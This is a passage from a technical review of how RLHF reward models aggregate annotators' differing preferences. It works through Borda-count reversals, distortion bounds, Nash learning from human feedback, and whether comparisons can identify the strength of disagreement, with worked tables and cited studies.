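The flattening can be severe. In the synthetic test described earlier, responses numbered from 0 to 1 have an average utility equal to their number, but for those from 0.8 upwards a hidden coin flip either doubles the utility or reduces it to zero. The Borda count rises to 0.90 just below 0.8, then drops to 0.45 because half the annotators rank the responses from 0.8 upwards last. The response at 1 has the highest average utility, yet its Borda count is only 0.55, the same as the response at 0.45. The standard reward model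 that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on such comparisons closely followed the Borda count.

Giving less weight to strong preferences can be reasonable. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a percentile limits how much any one person can sway the result.

### When the majority is right about every pair

In Xing's example of uneven attention, the majority is right about every pair, but the pooled reward still ranks the wrong response first. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that differences in taste can have the same effect, even when the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility.

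| Response | 60% of annotators | 30% of annotators | 10% of annotators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Annotators prefer A to both B and C by 60–40, and B to C by 90–10. A's win rates sum to 1.2 and B's to 1.3, so the pooled reward ranks B first. B's large win over C more than makes up for its loss to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit predicts that 54% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

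Response A is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other response head-to-head. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), RLHF-style training inherits the Borda count's known tendency to pass over such winners in favour of consensus options.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to vote dishonestly. The 60% who love A prefer B to C, but if more than a sixth of them voted for C over B, B would lose enough comparisons for A to take first place.

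### Three lengths of summary

Annotators in the previous examples always choose the response they prefer. Shirali and colleagues show that rankings can also reverse when each person's choices follow BT. In their example, three equally common types of user judge summaries of three lengths.

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4/3 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
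| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4/3 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward. Yet against the short one, it gets 73.1% of the votes from types 1 and 3 but 4.7% of those from type 2, which is 50.3% overall. By symmetry, it beats the long one by the same margin, so the pooled reward ranks it first.

Two users each prefer medium responses to short ones by 1 reward point, and a third prefers short by 3 points, so short has the higher average reward. Under Bradley–Terry, each mild preference puts that user's probability of choosing medium 23.1 percentage points above an even split, while the strong preference puts the third user's 45.3 percentage points below. The two mild preferences together slightly outweigh the strong one, so the pooled reward ranks medium above short.

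The reversed ranking does little harm here, because the pooled reward for the medium summary is only 0.013 higher than for the others. If the reference model writes all three lengths equally often and the KL penalty has a strength of 1, the trained policy writes medium summaries 33.6% of the time instead of 33.3%, and average reward falls by about 0.001. Training on the true average reward would have cut medium summaries to 26.4% and raised average reward by 0.023, so most of the loss is this missed improvement. A developer who generates many drafts and picks the one with the highest pooled reward would lose more, because they would always pick a medium summary, which has an average reward of 1 instead of 4/3.

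The example is also sensitive to small changes in its numbers. If type 3 gave the medium summary 0.9 instead of 1, that summary would get 49.6% of the votes against each rival, and the pooled reward would rank it last, as the average does.

### The ranking depends on which responses people compare

A response's win rate depends on its opponents, so adding an unpopular response to the data can reverse the ranking of two others. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user.

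| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the data contain only A and B, B wins 50.2% of the votes and gets the higher pooled reward. C is nobody's favourite, but A beats it 86% of the time while B beats it only 63% of the time, because type 1 annotators like B even less than C. When C appears in the data as often as A and B, A's pooled reward is 0.32 higher than B's, although B's average reward across annotators is still 0.5 higher than A's.

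More data would not help, because these are the exact vote shares. If the developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently, with probability $\mu(c)$ of drawing response $c$, then every term in the proof above gets the weight $\mu(c)$ and the pooled reward ranks responses by a weighted Borda count. In a variant of the example where both types give C a 4, raising C's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of A and B. If some pairs are more common than independent draws would make them, each response is compared with a different mix of other responses, and the Borda theorem no longer applies.

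Shirali and colleagues examined how often this could matter for real opinions, using 1,519 multiple-choice questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They grouped respondents by political leaning and estimated each group's reward for an answer from how often the group chose it. They calculated the Borda ranking with all answers equally common in the comparisons, then searched for another mix of answers that would change the ranking. Such a mix existed for 306 questions (20%), and for 136 of these it changed the top answer. In half of the 306 cases, shifting 23% of the probability from some answers to others was enough.

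For one of the questions, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of every group, while the average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. A 20% shift in the mix of answers was enough to change the Borda winner.

The 306 questions are those where a deliberately chosen mix *can* change the ranking. Two ordinary datasets would produce different rankings less often. The analysis also assumes that everyone with the same political leaning has the same rewards, which could hide disagreement within each group.

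### How much average utility can a developer lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost of learning from comparisons by a ratio called *distortion*:

$$\text{distortion}=\frac{\text{average utility of the best possible policy}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the worst possible population and with unlimited data. If the distortion is 2, people in that population get half the average utility they could have had. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa(u(x)-u(y))\big)$, where $\kappa$ measures how reliably people choose what they value more. If a person would choose a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of comparisons, $\kappa$ is $\ln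 99$, about 4.6.

The 0-to-1 scale is a substantive assumption. Adding 1 to all utilities would not change any votes, but it would turn a ratio of 0.4 to 0.2 into one of 1.4 to 1.2. The scale also sets the same limit for every user on how much they can care about a choice.

Distortion arises because the logistic curve flattens. At $\kappa=4.6$, a utility gap of 0.1 raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 61%, and a gap ten times as large raises it only to 99%. Per unit of utility, the small gap has 2.3 times as much effect on the vote. As the small gap shrinks towards zero, this ratio approaches

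$$D(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below $D(\kappa)$ when there are many possible responses. For example, suppose 18.7% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 81.3% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. At $\kappa=4.6$, every pair of responses then splits the vote evenly. A has an average utility of 0.187 and every other response has 0.081, but the votes don't distinguish A from the rest, so a developer choosing among hundreds of responses would almost certainly miss it.

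A Bradley–Terry model fits these votes perfectly by giving every response the same reward. So a close fit, like the one Xing found on Chatbot Arena, doesn't guarantee that the scores track average utility.

Gölz and colleagues show that standard RLHF has distortion of at most $D(\kappa)^2$ when there is no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model. The factor is squared because the Borda count compares the winner with the best response only through how each fares against the other responses in the data, and each of those comparisons can be misleading. For large $\kappa$, they show that RLHF's distortion is at least about $\kappa$, twice the unavoidable minimum.

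| Chance of choosing the worst response over the best | $\kappa$ | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF, no limit on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 12.0 |

Developers do limit drift from the reference model, and then RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$. The trouble arises when the comparison data are full of responses that the policy will hardly ever produce. Here is a version of Gölz and colleagues' construction with $\kappa=4.6$:

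| Response | 5% of users | 95% of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.22 | 0.209 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.050 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.950 |

Suppose C is 100 times as common in the comparisons as A or B, but the reference model almost never writes it. The limit on drift from the reference model then effectively restricts the policy to A and B. When users compare these two directly, 70% prefer A. But such comparisons are rare, so the pooled reward depends mostly on how often A and B each beat C. B wins 5.9% of its comparisons with C and A wins 5.1%, so the pooled reward ranks B above A. The policy therefore learns to write B, even though B's average utility is less than a quarter of A's.

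In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to this mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. If the comparisons come from the reference model itself, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to $\kappa$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. With a mismatch, the distortion in a representative case also grows in proportion to the largest log ratio between the two distributions. They conclude in their lay summary that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users differ. A developer should therefore be fairly safe from the exponential case when annotators compare the current model's own outputs, but has more reason to worry when reusing comparisons of other models' outputs.

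### Nash learning from human feedback

Another way to avoid the exponential case is to drop the single score. In Nash learning from human feedback, a developer estimates the vote share for each pair of responses and looks for a policy that no rival policy can beat. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes it as a two-player game:

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_1,\,y\sim\pi_2}\big[P(x\succ y)\big]$$

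The first player picks a policy, and the second picks the rival that does best against it. Any limit on drift applies to both players. If the votes form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the solution is a policy that mixes the three.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning is exactly $D(\kappa)$, with or without a limit on drift and whichever pairs annotators compare, as long as every pair appears. The proof is short. The game is symmetric, so the solution $\pi_N$ wins at least half the votes against every permitted rival. One of those rivals is $\pi^*$, the policy with the highest average utility. The logistic curve limits how much utility $\pi_N$ can lack and still win half the votes:

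$$0\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[P(x\succ y)\big]-\tfrac12\;\le\;\kappa\Big(\tfrac14\,\bar u(\pi_N)-\ell\,\bar u(\pi^*)\Big),\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\kappa)-\frac12}{\kappa}$$

Here $x$ comes from $\pi_N$ and $y$ from $\pi^*$. The logistic curve is steepest at the centre, where its slope is $\tfrac14$, and $\ell$ is its average slope from the centre to the largest possible gap. Rearranging gives $\bar u(\pi^*)/\bar u(\pi_N)\le 1/(4\ell)=D(\kappa)$.

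Nash learning needs no annotator identities, groups or score distributions. It uses the same pooled vote shares as the BT reward, but it compares the policy's possible responses with each other, however rare those comparisons are in the data. In the last example it would choose A over B, because 70% of users do.

But it has no better information about how strongly people feel. The next table shows the results of both methods on the earlier examples, with no limit on drift and all responses equally common in the data.

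| Example | Highest average reward | Pooled reward's choice | Nash learning's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grant | Mention it | Leave it out | Leave it out |
| Majority right on every pair | A | B | A |
| Summary length | Short or long | Medium | Medium |
| Unpopular third response | B | A | B |

Nash learning corrects the two errors that come from comparing two responses indirectly, through a third, but it still makes the two errors in which many weak preferences outvote a few strong ones.

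### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Gölz and colleagues' bounds describe populations constructed to be difficult. Shirali and colleagues report that in the Pew surveys, the Borda count and the average reward gave the same ranking for most questions. They suggest this is because political groups often answered in similar proportions, leaving little disagreement to aggregate.

They also tested much sharper disagreement by relabelling Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with three simulated types of user: one preferred long text, one short and one medium-length. A pooled reward trained on these labels still agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. A method that trained only on labels all three types agreed on reached 93.9%. Some of the pooled reward's errors therefore come from imperfect learning. Even the 4-point gap may overstate how much error pooling causes, because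 unanimous labels are also less noisy.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, treated 3,369 people's ratings from a tasting of four coffees as their utilities. They simulated one comparison per person in the training data and tested the resulting policies on other people's ratings. For six overlapping groups, including the whole population and groups defined by age, gender and coffee expertise, they compared the group's average utility with that under its own best fixed policy. When the simulated tasters always chose the coffee they had rated higher, $\kappa$ was infinite and there was no theoretical guarantee, but Nash learning's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28.

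That is tolerable, but serving all four coffees equally often would have been better for the worst-off group, with a distortion of 1.12. Nash learning raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several groups. Brodkey and colleagues reduced the worst-off group's distortion to 1.08 with a policy that is given each user's group memberships. They prove that the worst-case distortion of such a policy is at least $D(\kappa)$ if group membership reveals nothing about taste, but that a group's distortion approaches 1 if its members share a favourite that the policy is allowed to choose.

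The study did not test a Bradley–Terry reward, and people probably disagree about coffee in simpler ways than about chatbot answers. To measure the distortion of a pooled reward on real chatbot responses, researchers would need both votes and ratings on a scale that means the same thing to everyone.

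## Can comparisons reveal who disagrees, and how strongly?

A developer can use the average reward or the rewards of separate groups only if they can be learned from data. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Most preference data consist of anonymous votes, and even unlimited votes of this kind would leave much about the annotators undetermined.

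Suppose 60% of votes favour note A over note B, and each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Two very different populations could produce this split.

| Population | Share of people | Margin for A | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0.41 | 60% |
| Second | 82% | 1 | 73.1% |
| | 18% | −6 | 0.2% |

In the second population, most people mildly prefer A and a minority strongly prefers B. The average margin is 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 6 = −0.26, so the average reward favours B. In the first population, it favours A by 0.41. Fitting a single pooled reward gives a margin of 0.41 for A in both cases. Collecting more votes or fitting a more elaborate model to the same votes would not fix this.

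### Anonymous votes do not determine the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this (their Theorem 3.4). For any deterministic algorithm that receives unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses, there is some population for which its scores rank the responses differently from average utility. In their model, annotators always choose the response they prefer, so the strength of their preference doesn't affect their votes. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2 if the low-income students gain 10, but lowers it by 0.4 if they gain only 2. The votes are the same in both cases, so the algorithm must give the same ranking, which is wrong in at least one of them.

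Noisy choices carry some information about the strength of preferences, because people with strong preferences choose more consistently. But Shirali and colleagues show in Proposition 5.1 that the problem remains under any continuous formula for turning reward gaps into choice probabilities. This is true even if an algorithm only has to find the correct ranking slightly more often than by guessing. The number of votes it needs is allowed to depend on the average rewards, but not on how rewards vary between people.

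The proof dilutes a population with indifferent people. If only 1% of people keep their preferences, and their rewards become 100 times as large, the average reward stays the same but 99% of votes are coin flips. With further dilution, a dataset of any fixed size looks increasingly like pure coin flips, whichever response has the higher average, and no algorithm can find the right ranking from pure coin flips more often than chance.

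Anonymous votes also don't determine how much people differ. The variance of the margin across people is 0 in the first population and 7.2 in the second. According to Proposition 5.2, no M-estimator can consistently estimate this variance without information about annotators. An M-estimator is any method that, like Bradley–Terry training, minimises a sum of losses over separate data points, so its expected total loss on anonymous votes depends only on the vote shares.

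This is consistent with the favourable cases described earlier, such as independent deviations, where the pooled reward ranks responses by their average. In those cases, an assumption about the population supplies the information missing from the votes.

### Two answers from the same person

Knowing which votes came from the same person helps distinguish the two populations. If each annotator judged A and B twice, with independent answers, they would repeat their choice 52% of the time in the first population and 68% of the time in the second.

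Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what such data can determine. For each pair they define three quantities:

- $\mu$ is the share of votes for A minus the share for B.
- $\tau$ is persistent disagreement, the variance across people of each person's own $\mu$.
- $\alpha$ is the fraction of responses in which the annotator has no strict preference and, if forced to choose, flips a fair coin.

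Anonymous votes determine only $\mu$. The other two can take any non-negative values that satisfy

$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

For a 60–40 split, $\mu$ is 0.2, so $\alpha$ can be as high as 0.8, with 20% of people always choosing A and everyone else flipping a coin. Alternatively, $\alpha$ could be 0 and $\tau$ 0.96, with 60% always choosing A and 40% always choosing B.

Repeated answers determine $\tau$, which is twice the gap between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other. Abstentions determine $\alpha$. A developer needs both, because repeated answers alone don't show whether a person wavers between two responses or has no preference, and abstentions alone don't show whether people are wavering or have a lasting disagreement.

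Saravanan and colleagues simulated pairs that each needed one of three remedies: averaging out noise, personalising, or asking the user for more information. The vote shares were the same in all three groups. A rule based only on anonymous votes did little better than chance, and only a rule that combined repeated answers with abstentions reliably identified all three. In real use, their formula requires about 15,000 repeated answers and 61,000 ordinary votes to guarantee 95% confidence in classifying one pair when $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are 0.1 from the cut-offs. Such bounds are conservative, and the simulations used far less data, but a developer would probably have to estimate disagreement across many similar pairs instead of one at a time.

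Shirali and colleagues propose a way to do that without asking anybody the same question twice. They collect any two comparisons by the same person and train a model to predict the probability that the person chooses a given response in both. The developer then queries this model about A and B as if one person had judged them twice. Let $J_1$ be the predicted probability of choosing A both times, and $J_2$ the probability of choosing A first and B second. If $q$ is one person's chance of choosing A, then $J_1=\mathbb{E}[q^2]$ and $J_2=\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$. Their sum is the vote share, and the variance of the margin is approximately

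$$V=\frac{J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average margin. The numerator is the variance of $q$, and dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve converts it into units of reward.

This variance allows a correction to DPO. Ordinary DPO assumes that the vote share is $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. The corrected version uses the next term of the Taylor series:

$$P(A\succ B)\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

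Shirali and colleagues tested corrected DPO in a simulation with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle and three types of user, each with a different favourite. The average reward was highest near two of the favourites. Ordinary DPO favoured the third, which lay between them, while corrected DPO favoured the two with high average reward. Making the correction stronger than the theory recommends worked even better.

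The correction works less well when one side's preference is stronger than the other's, as in a third population where half the people prefer A by 2 and the other half prefer B by 0.75.

| Population | Vote share for A | Same answer twice | Average margin for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A by 0.41 | 60% | 52% | 0.41 |
| 82% prefer A by 1, 18% prefer B by 6 | 60% | 68% | −0.26 |
| Half prefer A by 2, half prefer B by 0.75 | 60% | 68% | 0.63 |

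Paired labels rule out the first population but can't distinguish the second from the third, whose averages favour different responses. The corrected formula gives a 60% share at more than one margin, and the one closest to zero is about 0.63. That margin is right for the third population, but for the second it is less accurate than the pooled reward's 0.41.

More repeats would eventually separate them, since each extra answer from the same person determines one more moment of the distribution of $q$. But very strong preferences would remain hard to measure, because someone who prefers B by 6 chooses A only about once in 400 tries, and someone who prefers B by 12 about once in 160,000. If the 18% preferred B by 12 instead of 6, the average margin would fall from −0.26 to −1.34, but the vote share would change by less than 0.05 percentage points.

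### Choosing among three responses

Another option is to keep the votes anonymous but show each person three responses. Chidambaram and colleagues analyse this with a linear reward, $r(x,y)=\beta^\top\psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ is a known list of features and $\beta$ contains the weights one person gives them. (This $\beta$ is again unrelated to the KL penalty.) They aim to learn the distribution of $\beta$ across people.

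Two-way choices can't reveal this distribution. If half the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half has weights $-\beta$, every pair of responses splits 50–50, whatever $\beta$ is. For example, suppose three notes have warmth scores of 1, 0 and −1, and half of annotators give warmth a weight of 3 while the other half give it −3. The pairwise votes look the same as if nobody cared about warmth. Asking annotators to choose the best of all three would distinguish the two cases.

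| Population | Warm note | Neutral note | Curt note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about warmth | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Half like warmth, half dislike it | 47.6% | 4.7% | 47.6% |

The neutral note is almost nobody's favourite in the divided population. More generally, an econometrics theorem that Jeremy Fox and colleagues published in 2012 shows that one choice per person from three or more options is enough to identify the whole distribution of $\beta$, given infinitely many people.

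The reason is easiest to see when the options are nearly identical, so that each of $n$ options has a chance of about $p=1/n$. If one option's reward rises by a small amount $\delta$, its chance rises by

$$p(1-p)\,\delta+\tfrac12\,p(1-p)(1-2p)\,\delta^2$$

When we average over people, the first term depends on the average of $\delta$ and the second on the average of $\delta^2$, which contains information about the variance of $\delta$. The second term vanishes with two options because $1-2p$ is zero, but it remains with three.

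Because of the first term, even two-way choices can reveal the average preference if the data include nearly identical responses and rewards change evenly between them. If a series of notes led from B to A in ten steps, each changing everyone's reward by a tenth of their total margin, 51.0% of the first population would choose the note closer to A from a neighbouring pair, but only 49.4% of the second would. The vote now agrees with the average reward in both populations, because the logistic curve is almost straight for small differences. Distinguishing the two shares takes roughly 4,000 votes. In the diluted populations from the impossibility proof, the steps would have to be ever smaller, so no fixed number of votes is always enough.

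The 2012 theorem has demanding conditions. The features must vary continuously, including around zero, and extreme weights must be rare enough that the moments of the weight distribution don't grow too fast. People's tastes must also be independent of the prompts and responses they see, which is doubtful when users write their own prompts.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated personalities that chose between short phrases describing behaviour. Personalities 1 and 2 had exactly opposite weights, and each user made only one choice. The researchers fitted several policies with expectation–maximisation and measured accuracy for each personality using the policy that suited it best.

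| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single DPO policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Several policies, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Several policies, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate policies, true personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but closed less than a third of the gap between using a single policy and knowing the personalities. They also slightly reduced accuracy for the third personality. Part of the gain may come from having more information per label, since each choice places one response above two others instead of one.

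With many two-way choices per person, a developer could estimate each person's $\beta$ separately. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log odds of each choice are linear in $\beta$, so estimating $\beta$ requires at least as many distinct comparisons as features. A language model's internal representation typically has thousands of features, far more than the comparisons most people provide. If the population contains only a few types, however, two comparisons per person can reveal a lot. In the warmth example, people who chose the warmer note once would choose it again 91% of the time.

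### Longer rankings

A ranking contains several linked choices by one person. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by assuming that people pick their favourite, then their favourite of the rest, and so on. For three responses,

$$P(A\succ B\succ C)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}+e^{r(C)}}\times\frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(B)}+e^{r(C)}}$$

A mixture of Plackett–Luce models gives each type of annotator its own rewards. *MoPLEx* (2026) fits such mixtures to language models by training an adapter (a small set of additional weights) for each type. Its method needs as little as a third of the computing time and memory required to calculate the full Plackett–Luce model. The paper also names identifiability as a key problem, because two different mixtures can produce the same distribution of rankings.

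Longer rankings help because they provide more independent frequencies from which to estimate the unknowns. For one prompt with $m$ responses and $k$ annotator types, the unknowns are $m-1$ reward differences for each type and $k-1$ population shares, or $km-1$ in total. An unlimited number of full rankings of the $m$ responses provides $m!-1$ independent frequencies.

| Responses ranked | Independent frequencies | Unknowns, two types | Unknowns, three types |
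|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 23 | 7 | 11 |

Having enough frequencies is necessary for a unique solution but doesn't guarantee one. With too few, the data for a single prompt can't determine the types, so a model has to rely on patterns across prompts.

Some developers already collect rankings. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and OpenAI trained on all the pairs in each ranking. A Bradley–Terry loss treats those pairs as separate comparisons, so it doesn't use the fact that one person produced them all.

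### Means and spreads in a Gaussian model

A Gaussian reward model describes each response by a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ instead of assigning people to types. Fang and colleagues prove that two kinds of change leave all of its predicted vote shares the same:

$$(r,s)\to(r+b,\;s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(r,s)\to(c\,r,\;c\,s)\quad\text{for any }c>0$$

The constant $b$ cancels when the model subtracts one mean from the other, and $c$ cancels when it divides the difference by the combined spread. Since annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own $b$ and $c$. Votes alone therefore don't determine whether people disagree more about the responses to one prompt than about those to another.

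Fang and colleagues call this a fundamental failure of identifiability, but their proof shows only that the overall shift and scale are undetermined. The relative spreads of responses to one prompt can still affect the votes, as they did when the warm note beat the plain note more often than the joking one.

Whether votes determine the relative spreads completely is a separate question. With three responses to a prompt, there are three vote shares and, once the shift and scale are fixed, four unknowns. A developer would therefore need at least four responses per prompt, and even then the answer can be very hard to find. These two models have quite different spreads:

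| Response | First model: mean | First model: spread | Second model: mean | Second model: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.32 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2.61 | 1.55 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 4.26 | 1.74 |

Both predict that the better response wins 76% of votes between neighbours, 92% between responses two places apart and 98% between A and D. For each of the six pairs, the two predictions differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. Votes can show that a response is divisive if others of similar average quality are not, but they show almost nothing about disagreement that rises steadily with quality.

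### Threshold labels on single responses

Judgements of single responses can fix both the scale and the spreads. Fang and colleagues ask whether a response's score exceeds each of two thresholds, $\tau_1<\tau_2$, which they call anchors. (These are unrelated to the persistent disagreement $\tau$ above.) Let $q_k$ be the probability that the score is above $\tau_k$, and let $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. The Gaussian model gives two equations, $r-\tau_1=s\,z_1$ and $r-\tau_2=s\,z_2$. Subtracting one from the other gives the spread, and then the mean follows:

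$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 2 and 4. If 97.7% of people score the plain note above 2 and 2.3% score it above 4, then $z_1=2$ and $z_2=-2$, so the note has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the shares for the joking note are 69.1% and 30.9%, its mean is also 3 but its standard deviation is 2. A single threshold would not be enough. For example, a threshold at 3 would not distinguish the notes, because both have half their scores above it.

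The result depends on the scores following a bell curve. If half of annotators gave the joking note 5 and half gave it 1, half the scores would exceed each threshold, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ would both be zero and the formula would divide by zero. The thresholds must also mean the same thing to everybody, or the model will count differences in strictness as differences in taste.

The proof requires the fraction of people who would place a response above each threshold, but the labels that Fang and colleagues use in practice give only a yes or no. They take one score for each response, either from another reward model or from a weighted sum of a judge's ratings, and check whether it exceeds each threshold. A flexible enough model trained on unlimited labels of this kind would predict them with near certainty, which corresponds to a spread close to zero. With limited data, the learned spread partly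 measures how hard it is to predict the scorer. The anchored models predicted votes better in the paper's tests, but that doesn't show that their spreads measure human disagreement. Asking several people whether each response is good enough would fit the theory better.

### Learning the average from unanimous labels

The richest data that Shirali and colleagues consider contain a label from every type of user for every pair. Suppose there are $n$ equally common types, and type $u$ prefers A by a margin of $\Delta_u$. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that this type chooses A are $e^{\Delta_u}$. The types choose independently, so

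$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})}=\prod_u e^{\Delta_u}=e^{\,n\bar\Delta}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average margin. Among unanimous pairs, the log odds are therefore exactly $n$ times the average margin. This leads to a simple loss. If all types choose A, the loss is $-\log\sigma(n\,h)$, where $h$ is the model's margin for A. If all choose B, it is $-\log\sigma(-n\,h)$. If the types disagree, the pair contributes nothing. With unlimited data, a reward model trained this way learns the average reward, and a DPO policy becomes the best policy for the average reward.

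In the earlier summary-length example, the medium summary narrowly beats the short one, although the short one has the higher average. But when all three types agree, they choose the short summary 73% of the time. The type that strongly prefers short summaries chooses the medium one less than 5% of the time, so unanimous votes for the medium summary are rare. Training with this loss thus estimates how strong a preference is from how rarely people go against it. If people always chose their favourite, these three types would never agree, and the loss would provide no information about the pair.

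This approach leaves much of the data unused. In this example, all three types agree only 9% of the time. If ten types were all undecided about a pair, they would agree 0.2% of the time.

No better loss of this kind exists when there are more than three types. Theorem 6.2 applies to losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the policy and the reference model. If such a loss leads to the best policy for every possible set of Bradley–Terry users, it must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

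The proof can be illustrated with four types. Types 1 and 2 have equally strong and opposite preferences, so they nearly always split and cancel out in the average. Types 3 and 4 are less certain and choose A with probabilities $q_3$ and $q_4$. Four patterns of labels are then possible, none of them unanimous. The loss must be lowest at the true average margin, so the slopes for the four patterns, weighted by how often each occurs, must sum to zero there. Similar cases with only one uncertain type fix the ratios between the slopes. Substituting these ratios leaves

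$$g\,(2q_3-1)(2q_4-1)=0$$

where $g$ is the slope for one of the patterns. This must hold for all values of $q_3$ and $q_4$, so $g$ is zero and the pattern has no influence on training. With only three types, one of the four patterns would be unanimous, so the argument no longer works.

Under the theorem, disagreements can still contain information about the average. A developer can use all the labels by training a reward model for each type and averaging the results, as described earlier. The corrected DPO loss also uses disagreements but is only approximately right.

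Shirali and colleagues used this loss in the test described earlier, where three simulated types of user relabelled Anthropic's data. They also tried it with DPO. The table shows how often the learned ranking matched the ranking by average reward on 17,104 test pairs, after training on 160,800 pairs.

| Method | One label from a random type | Unanimous labels | Range of gains over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
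| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% | 1.9 to 6.6 points |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% | 1.0 to 8.7 points |

The unanimous loss did better in all five runs, for both reward models and DPO, but it also had far more labels. When the three types disagreed on a pair, the researchers kept drawing new labels from all three until they agreed, rather than discarding the pair. A pair on which all three were undecided would need 12 labels on average, and one as contested as the two summaries would need about 32. The ordinary methods received one label per pair. A fairer test would give every method the same number of labels.

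## Does modelling disagreement predict preferences better?

A distributional model can beat a Bradley–Terry (BT) reward for reasons unrelated to modelling a distribution. It may have been trained on vote shares while the BT model was trained on majority labels, or it may have had ratings that the BT model lacked. The fair baseline is a BT reward trained on soft labels or on every vote separately, with the same extra information as the distributional model and with its output treated as a probability. Few experiments fully meet this standard, though several include a pair of models that comes close.

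### Spotting contested pairs

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al.) trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with majority labels and once with every vote as a separate example. It then measured each model's average confidence in the response it scored higher, using 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

| Training labels | Confidence when annotators agree on a winner | Confidence when most annotators call a tie |
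|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority | 79% | 66% |
| MultiPref, every vote | 67% | 58% |
| HelpSteer2, majority | 75% | 67% |
| HelpSteer2, every vote | 72% | 63% |

Even models trained on every vote were about as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every vote shrank the margins on all kinds of pairs. The MultiPref model trained this way agreed with 65% of individual votes, so a typical confidence of around 60–67% was about right on average. The network couldn't predict from the text which pairs would divide people, so it lowered its confidence on all of them. The model trained on majority labels was no better at identifying contested pairs and was also overconfident.

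Zhang and colleagues also tested how well different models could identify contested pairs, meaning those with strong preferences on both sides. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random contested pair a higher "contested" score than a random uncontested pair, so random guessing gives 0.5. For single-score models, they treated a small difference between the two responses' scores as a sign that the pair was contested.

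| Model | MultiPref: votes predicted | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: votes predicted | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
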